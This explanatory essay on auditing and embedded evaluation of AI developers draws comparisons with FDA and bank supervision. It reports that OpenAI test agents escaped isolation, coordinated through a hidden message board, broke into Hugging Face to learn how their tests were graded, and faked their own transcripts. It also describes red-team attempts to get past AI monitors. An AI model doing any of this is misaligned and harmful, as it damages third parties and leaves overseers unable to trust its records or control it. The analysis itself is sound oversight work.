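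The auditors also knew what sort of thing they were looking for. Every model in AuditBench had exactly one planted behaviour. An examiner at a real company doesn't know how many faults there are, if any, so she also has to decide when to stop looking.

### What did METR learn about the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It switched off its usual safeguards against hacking and gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from a test called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, without internet access. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

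OpenAI then invited outsiders to study what its agents had done. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises between 29 July and 16 August. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had turned an internal store of software packages into a message board and communicated through it. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for ways to fool the program that marked the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the marking worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

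This account is based on a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put the records together.

That question mattered because OpenAI had chosen the records. At first it supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. The investigators noted this limitation in a draft, and OpenAI invited them back to study 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. To check that few agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. FDA's investigators cross-checked Ava's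 records in much the same way.

The agents had also faked entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts, about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The fakes that the investigators found were small and obvious, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. Because the software under examination can falsify records, as people do in a drug plant, an examiner would want some logs that the models cannot reach.

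Many transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they used AI agents to analyse them, which consumed about $400,000 of free credit from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes, tended to describe the attackers too charitably, and could have deliberately misled the investigators, although nobody caught them doing so.

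The visit had other limits, which Jackson and Ford (2026) called "terrifying" in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*. The investigators couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down. The seven questions they had agreed on with OpenAI did not include how the behaviour arose in training, whether the company's safeguards were adequate, or how well it had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and it cut some details of how the main model was trained and used.

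According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a broader investigation that would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

### Would a test of the finished model have caught it?

OpenAI's report shows that the trouble began two months before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
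|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package store |
| 26 May | Agents use a flaw in the store to reach the internet; around this time an OpenAI team notices the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to take the store offline and make repairs |
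| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A further alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the break-in |

When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting around the limits of their environment. In one of the training runs behind the main model, such probing became more common. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply.

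Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem. It gives three general reasons for looking earlier: a model can do harm inside the company developing it long before release, many risks depend on the developer's controls as much as on the model, and a model may recognise that it is being tested.

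The incident supports much of this argument. OpenAI never intended to release the model that ran about 95% of the agents, so no pre-release test would have covered it. A test of an OpenAI product might also have looked reassuring. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools.

But Apollo overstates this slightly. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, is also available to the public, and an outside tester who removed its safeguards and gave it impossible tasks might have seen the same tendency. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so a tester who used only solvable tasks would probably have seen much less of the tendency.

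In Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), the company proposes that outsiders examine three things from a model's training:

- Intermediate versions of the model, because a bad habit may be visible halfway through training and hidden by the end.
- The training data and the tasks the model practised on, because these can show whether training rewarded the habit.
- A log of what the developer noticed during training and what it changed in response.

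The log could reveal a problem that is hard to see in the finished model. If a developer sees alarming statements in a model's reasoning and trains the model on examples that sound more pleasant, the statements may disappear while the tendency behind them remains. Each such correction can be sensible, but after many of them the reasoning is weaker evidence of the model's tendencies.

Developers have good reason to hesitate, because these are some of their most valuable secrets. Apollo suggests that outsiders analyse bulk data on the developer's own computers, so they can't take much away. That does not protect a secret short enough to remember, such as a new training method. For a trial, a developer could share an old training run, or only the training data used between two versions that behave differently. Apollo plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became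 standard.

An examiner at OpenAI in June might not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own staff had looked at some of the evidence but did not understand what it meant, and an outsider reading the alert of 27 June might have made the same mistake. The examiner would have had a better chance if she had asked whether anything similar had happened before, because another team at the company had noticed the message board a month earlier.

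She might also have learned something by talking to employees. The New York Times reported that two of them had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly to keep releases on time, according to the passage quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The newspaper saw the messages, though its account also relies on unnamed workers. At Able, too, people inside the company knew about the problem before the inspectors did.

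### What should she ask for?

The four kinds of failure call for different evidence, and the Hugging Face incident had elements of all of them.

| Kind of failure | What the examiner needs | What it would have shown at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Missing control | Safeguard settings, access rights, and a list of the activities that monitors cover | Agents on many separate tasks shared one login for the package store |
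| False or missing record | Transcripts, plus logs that neither the model nor, ideally, the company can alter | Faked entries in at least 96 transcripts |
| Fault visible in logs or complaints | Alerts, incident reports, notes of decisions, and staff interviews | Two alerts before the break-in, and the employees' emails |
| Rare or conditional behaviour | Training records, intermediate versions, logs of internal use, and permission to run and retrain copies | Agents that mostly misbehaved on impossible tasks |

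The shared login is the easiest of these to find. FDA investigators cited Ava for the same weakness without needing a deep understanding of chromatography software. OpenAI began removing the shared login from new work on 5 July, but the agents found another way to communicate within days. An examiner would therefore have been right to insist on this repair, but it would not have stopped the agents from communicating.

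Checking whether a company's monitoring works is harder. AI developers increasingly use AI models to watch other AI models, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (Jotautaitė, 2026) proposes six claims that outsiders could test, such as whether the monitors cover every use of a model inside the company and whether the company discloses what they find. Some of this can be tested directly. For example, OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying, so an examiner could have an agent break a rule harmlessly and time the response.

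Logs of internal use can support only limited conclusions. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence, including that its models never tried to subvert its controls during internal use. But by the rule of three, finding no attempts in 30,000 randomly chosen sessions would show only that attempts occur in fewer than one session in 10,000. A company that runs a million sessions a week could still have nearly 100 attempts each week.

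### How much assurance could all this give?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access, much as outside testers of AI models usually do now. Higher levels require deeper access and let auditors rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors would check continuously and could reach a reliable conclusion even if the company were trying to deceive them. Countries could rely on this level of assurance in a treaty.

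Brundage and colleagues do not consider the highest level feasible yet, because auditors lack the tools to rule out deception by a determined company. During METR's visit, for example, the investigators could check one set of OpenAI's records against another, but OpenAI had supplied both. To detect a coordinated deception, they would have needed evidence that OpenAI did not control, such as measurements from the computer chips.

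Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways of using hardware to monitor AI development and finds that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. One of these is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts the chip's calculations. Chip makers might need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and it could take another four years before enough chips had them.

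### What could a treaty inspector verify?

Proposals for treaties on AI mostly deal with a narrower question, which is whether a country is training AI models it has promised not to train. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, describe three kinds of visit:

- At a data centre, inspectors could check its size and whether its equipment follows the agreed rules.
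- At a chip factory, they could check how many chips it makes and whether the design is permitted.
- At an AI developer, they could interview staff, read documents and training records, and possibly review code.

Even a visit to a data centre may not reveal what its computers have been doing, because the same machines could be used to train a model or forecast the weather. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect a forbidden training run.

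A government that wanted to cheat could hide a data centre from inspectors or spread the work over several small ones. Inspectors therefore also need ways to find undeclared sites, such as satellite images, electricity records, customs data and tips from insiders. Each of these has weaknesses. For example, a country can disguise its electricity use or keep a secret project so small that few people could report it.

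Software can help distinguish AI training from ordinary computing. Ansari cites a system that recognised training jobs with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested such systems against people trying to fool them, and errors would cause trouble even without deception. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs are secret training runs, and the system classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the secret runs but also raise about 50 false alarms, and inspectors would have to investigate them all.

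A successful treaty inspection also does not show whether a permitted model is safe. The ExploitGym agents could have run in a declared data centre, on legal chips, within every limit on computing power.

### What does the law let officials see?

The nearest European equivalent to FDA's power of entry is Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. Under its Article 14, national authorities can make unannounced inspections and enter a company's business premises. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act applies these rules to AI. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, it also gives authorities full access to documents and the data used for training and testing. They can demand source code only if they need it to judge whether the system complies, and only after checks of the data and documents have proved insufficient.

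The large models behind chatbots fall under a different part of the act. Article 92 allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate such a model when the documents it has requested are not enough, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. The office can demand access to the model, including source code, and appoint outside experts. Article 92 does not allow it to enter premises, but Article 75, as adopted in 2024, gives it the powers of a national authority when a company builds a product on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

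| Law | What officials can get | Can they enter premises? |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk AI systems | Documents, training and test data, and sometimes source code | Yes |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Documents, access to the model, and source code | Not under Article 92 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | No |
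| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans and incident reports | No |

Under the act, Articles 74 and 92 apply from 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in. The detailed requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start the same day. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

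The EU's duty to report incidents may also not have covered the most important model in this case, which OpenAI used only internally (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The EU AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a product goes on the market. A limit like the FDA's on inspecting research data would leave a similar gap at an AI developer.

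California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers some risks from internal use. The largest developers must send the state summaries of how they assess these risks, and must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The break-in may not count, because a loss of control qualifies only if someone died or was injured, although a separate clause on models that deceive their developers might apply. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, which could help if the decisive information again comes from inside a company. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will require incident reports within 72 hours.

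Reports have the same weakness as any desk review, because the company decides what goes into them. Ansari makes a similar criticism of rules based on how much computing power a company uses to train a model. The EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

METR's investigators visited OpenAI by agreement, without relying on any of these powers. The visit took place before the AI Office could use Article 92, and OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) reports that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification mandatory, and that OpenAI has backed that provision. How much the requirement would achieve depends partly on who chooses the questions, since METR's agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had been good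 enough.

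## Do examiners who stay on site see more?

Examiners who stay on site probably see more than visitors, but before two well-documented bank losses, they missed part of the problem and did too little about the part they saw. The banks' record matters here because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervisors as a precedent in September 2026 when he promised to embed outside evaluators in his company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the passage and attacks it.

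### JPMorgan: nobody asked why the risk had halved

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The traders worked in London for the Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's spare deposits. One of them built positions so large that rivals called him the "London Whale".

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners working at JPMorgan. The New York Times reported that regulators had put none in this unit's London or New York offices. A US Senate subcommittee later reconstructed what the examiners knew in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

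The bank did not tell the OCC that the portfolio had grown more than tenfold in 2011, to $51 billion, or that it had tripled again by the end of March 2012. It left the portfolio out of routine reports and answered questions with general assurances and combined totals. Examiners who work inside a bank but rely on reports like these are doing a desk review.

Other warnings did reach the OCC. In January 2012 the unit exceeded its limit on "value at risk", an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank reported this to the OCC and mentioned that a new model would soon lower the figure by 44%. When the bank switched models at the end of the month, the unit's value at risk fell by about half, although the traders had not reduced their positions. The OCC did not ask why. It also failed to notice that some of the unit's monthly reports had stopped arriving.

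The model ran on spreadsheets, and staff copied numbers from one to another by hand. JPMorgan's own investigation found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of by their average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average (105) gives the correct answer, 9.5%, but dividing it by the sum (210) gives 4.8%. The mistake halved the apparent volatility and so lowered the value at risk.

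An examiner could have seen that something was wrong without finding that formula, by asking who had tested the new model and what had changed in the portfolio. Drug inspectors ask much the same questions of a laboratory that has updated its software.

When newspapers wrote about the trades in April 2012, the OCC asked questions but at first accepted the bank's assurances. On 10 May the bank disclosed losses of about $2 billion.

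Examiners had also had an earlier chance in 2010, when the OCC told the unit to document its investment decisions and the head of the unit objected strongly. Two years later, the Senate investigators found the unit had still not properly documented this portfolio's purpose. The Federal Reserve's inspector general reported in 2014 that the New York Fed, which also supervised JPMorgan, had planned two examinations of the unit and carried out neither.

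### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups, failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion. The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision seven weeks later. The San Francisco Fed had assigned a dedicated team to the bank, an arrangement closer to a resident examiner's continuous attention than to occasional visits.

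The team failed to see how fragile the bank had become as it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and had repeatedly broken its own limits on that risk. Like JPMorgan, it changed its risk calculation after exceeding a limit. In April 2022 it revised its assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits in the bank, which lowered the measured risk even though the bank still held the same bonds and owed the same deposits.

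The team did see many other problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Supervisors had criticised how it managed its cash in November 2021 and how its board and managers controlled risk in May 2022. They lowered its rating that summer and began to draft a formal agreement on fixing the problems. They still had not issued it when the bank collapsed, 16 months after the findings on cash management. According to the review, supervisors had come under pressure to gather more evidence before acting.

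More examiners might have helped with the interest-rate risk, but they would have made little difference to the 31 findings, because those were already on record.

Both cases come from the list of disasters, so they are weak evidence of how often resident examiners prevent one. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser ran a better test in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), comparing similar banks that got different amounts of supervisors' time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get extra attention, so a bank can receive more because the other banks in its district are smaller. Banks that got more attention held safer loans and had steadier results, and they grew just as fast. The study suggests that continuous supervision does some good, but it measured hours of attention, which supervisors can spend outside the bank.

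### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether his company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

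Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). That pledge is looser, because a company could keep it by hiring an outside tester for a few weeks, without giving anyone an employee's access.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators.

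OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Two of them, Apollo Research and METR, were already familiar with its models. The others were Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for studying AI systems, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying the internal workings of those systems. OpenAI said the first assessments would cover models in training and in internal use, and would focus on safeguards and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended).

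The agreement with METR at Anthropic and the one with Apollo at OpenAI show how different "embedded" arrangements can be.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| People and time | Six staff, with continuing access | Six staff, for four months |
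| Tools | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models and versions from training, relevant training data, records of changes, monitoring systems, and computing power |
| Right to publish | Anthropic cannot veto a report | Apollo will publish two reports |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove information in narrow categories set in advance | OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
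| Comment on redactions | METR can say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

The Anthropic terms come from the company's announcement. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) relays much of it in Ukrainian. Anthropic can redact information including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. It also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

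OpenAI gave METR a narrower job than Anthropic did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. METR will choose its own priorities within that run and can examine intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. If the Hugging Face break-in had originated in a different run, this assessment could have missed the cause. The two organisations also have a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitors again.

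Goodfire, by contrast, reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic gives it free tokens for using its models. No statute requires either company to keep evaluators on site. A bank cannot make the OCC's examiners leave, and a drug plant that refuses entry to FDA inspectors can face a warrant. An AI company can withdraw an agreement or let it lapse, and the main risk is to its reputation.

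The law generally keeps bank examiners' findings confidential, and the public saw their letters to Silicon Valley Bank only after the bank had failed. METR can publish its conclusions while there is still time to react, but it cannot order Anthropic to act on them.

### What did METR find at Anthropic?

In its largest assessment so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, new generations can arrive sooner, leaving less time to check each one.

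METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal figures on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of this took place before Anthropic announced METR's new access, so the results only partly test the October terms.

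METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR changed other assumptions, such as how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

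The baseline is another weak point. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger than it is. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had been too low or the company tunes its models to such tests less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, if the rate had doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI. METR called its 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave that estimate little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training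 run to finish.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic crosses it if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to its research, and AI is plausibly the cause. It therefore matters whether the speedup is just under or just over a factor of two.

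In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered an overall speedup above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

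In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration. It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Inspectors look for this kind of discrepancy, where a public summary is more reassuring than the record behind it. METR needed the private document to find it, but may not have needed to work on site at Anthropic. The unreleased models' scores and the interviews required deeper access. For example, METR learned when most Anthropic staff had gained access to a model that the company never released. Someone who follows only public launches would not know that the model had existed or that researchers were using it.

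Anthropic has since changed its position. In early November, it warned in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published, it declared that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's findings may have prompted the change, or Anthropic may have reached the same view by itself. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, had already concluded from the published text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

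### Did moving in make a difference?

METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year before the October announcement, mostly from documents, and had found faults that way too. In the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, METR judged that the evidence was not enough to show that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted the conclusion anyway because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

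A careful reader can therefore catch a good deal from outside, but she can't, for example, attack the company's defences to see whether they hold. METR's *Updates* lists two such exercises in 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both attempts uncovered new vulnerabilities.

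These results are among the clearest from inside access because they depend little on interpretation. If a tester slips something past a monitor, the company can repeat the attempt, fix the monitor and try again. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

Nobody has compared embedded evaluators with visiting ones at the same company, or a company that has embedded evaluators with one that doesn't. In the medical device study, recall risk rose when the same investigator kept returning to a plant, and that finding becomes more relevant the longer embedded evaluators stay. The OCC rotates the examiner in charge of each large bank every five years to limit such familiarity.

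### What can a reader check?

Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", in a statement quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is much better than omitting evidence without saying so, because readers know where the gaps are, though they still have to take a lot on trust.

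| METR's finding | What an outsider can examine | What she has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | Epoch AI's public scores for released models, and how METR's result moves with its assumptions | Anthropic's scores for unreleased models |
| AI caused about 80% of the speed-up | The arguments that METR could publish | The redacted evidence, and METR's weighing of it |
| The August report understated the speed-up | The wording of the public report | METR's account of the private one |

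METR had to trust Anthropic too, because it worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. An FDA investigator in the same position would have read the laboratory's electronic records without watching anyone repeat a test. This kind of review catches a report that does not match the data, as it did in August, but not data that were wrong from the start. Nobody has suggested that Anthropic's scores were wrong.

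Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up. This is a serious reason, because publishing evidence that explains how to make AI research go faster could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell how many of the removed passages would have helped a competitor.

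Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than its October announcement suggested. It had announced narrow categories, but METR wrote that for this assessment the company could remove "any non-public information". Older terms may have applied, since the work began in August. They certainly applied to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covered another part of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, although it removed nothing. METR expects later work to fall under different terms, so its next assessment should show how narrow the new categories are in practice.

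### Are the evaluators independent enough?

Gyges answered no in September, before the detailed terms and the November findings came out. Gyges mainly objects that METR's staff are too close to Anthropic's. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside.

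Gyges argues that METR also has financial ties to AI companies. METR refuses cash from them but accepts tokens, which would cost an ordinary customer a great deal. Its recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the $10 million to reach METR but admits having no proof.

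Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR seems to meet the first condition as an organisation, and it has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Free tokens are a smaller problem than a fee because METR can't spend them on salaries, but they are still useful to METR, which used most of them to analyse data. Social ties are harder to address because more funding doesn't reduce them.

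Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employed thousands of people. But the OCC had even fewer examiners relative to the size of the company they examined. JPMorgan had roughly 260,000 employees in 2012, or about 4,000 for each resident examiner. Anthropic would need 24,000 employees to have the same ratio with six evaluators. The comparison is rough because most of JPMorgan's staff worked in ordinary branches, but the OCC's trouble in 2012 was where its examiners sat and what they failed to ask. Six people could do useful work at Anthropic if they chose their questions well, though they could still miss a great deal.

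The criticism about authority is the strongest. METR can't fine Anthropic, halt a training run or insist on staying, so Gyges predicts that it will avoid giving offence. METR has admitted to something similar. Earlier in 2026 it ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, any of which could have withdrawn without the public knowing. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the need for good relationships with the companies affected METR's choices. METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It stood by those conclusions but wrote that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

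The November assessment counts somewhat against Gyges's prediction, because METR publicly contradicted Anthropic's statement about its own risks. But this contradiction was fairly easy for Anthropic to accept, since Amodei had been warning since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and investors may not mind hearing that a company is improving its products twice as fast. A finding that Anthropic had broken a promise or hidden an incident would be a harder test.

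In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. Companies would then gain less from choosing a friendly evaluator, because outsiders could see if the work was poor. She also thinks it is premature to talk of "auditing", since most of what AI companies say about safety is too vague to verify. Her argument answers doubts about independence well only when the evidence is left unredacted, and in November most of the best evidence was redacted.

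### OpenAI's narrower offer

Mowshowitz objects instead that OpenAI has not done what Altman promised, because each assessor can look only at what its agreement covers. An employee who found something worrying in another project could follow it up, while an assessor might have to ask for permission. He does credit OpenAI with voluntarily picking four credible organisations and giving them worthwhile questions. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it announced them.

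Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Employees may speak more freely if they know that a casual remark won't appear in a report, and some of what they say will be mistaken. But the restriction could matter a great deal, because people inside the company revealed the fraud at Able, and employees at Canton told FDA that tests had never taken place. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that her team ignored an alert. If the alert is missing from the records Apollo can see, and OpenAI declines to confirm her account, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions.
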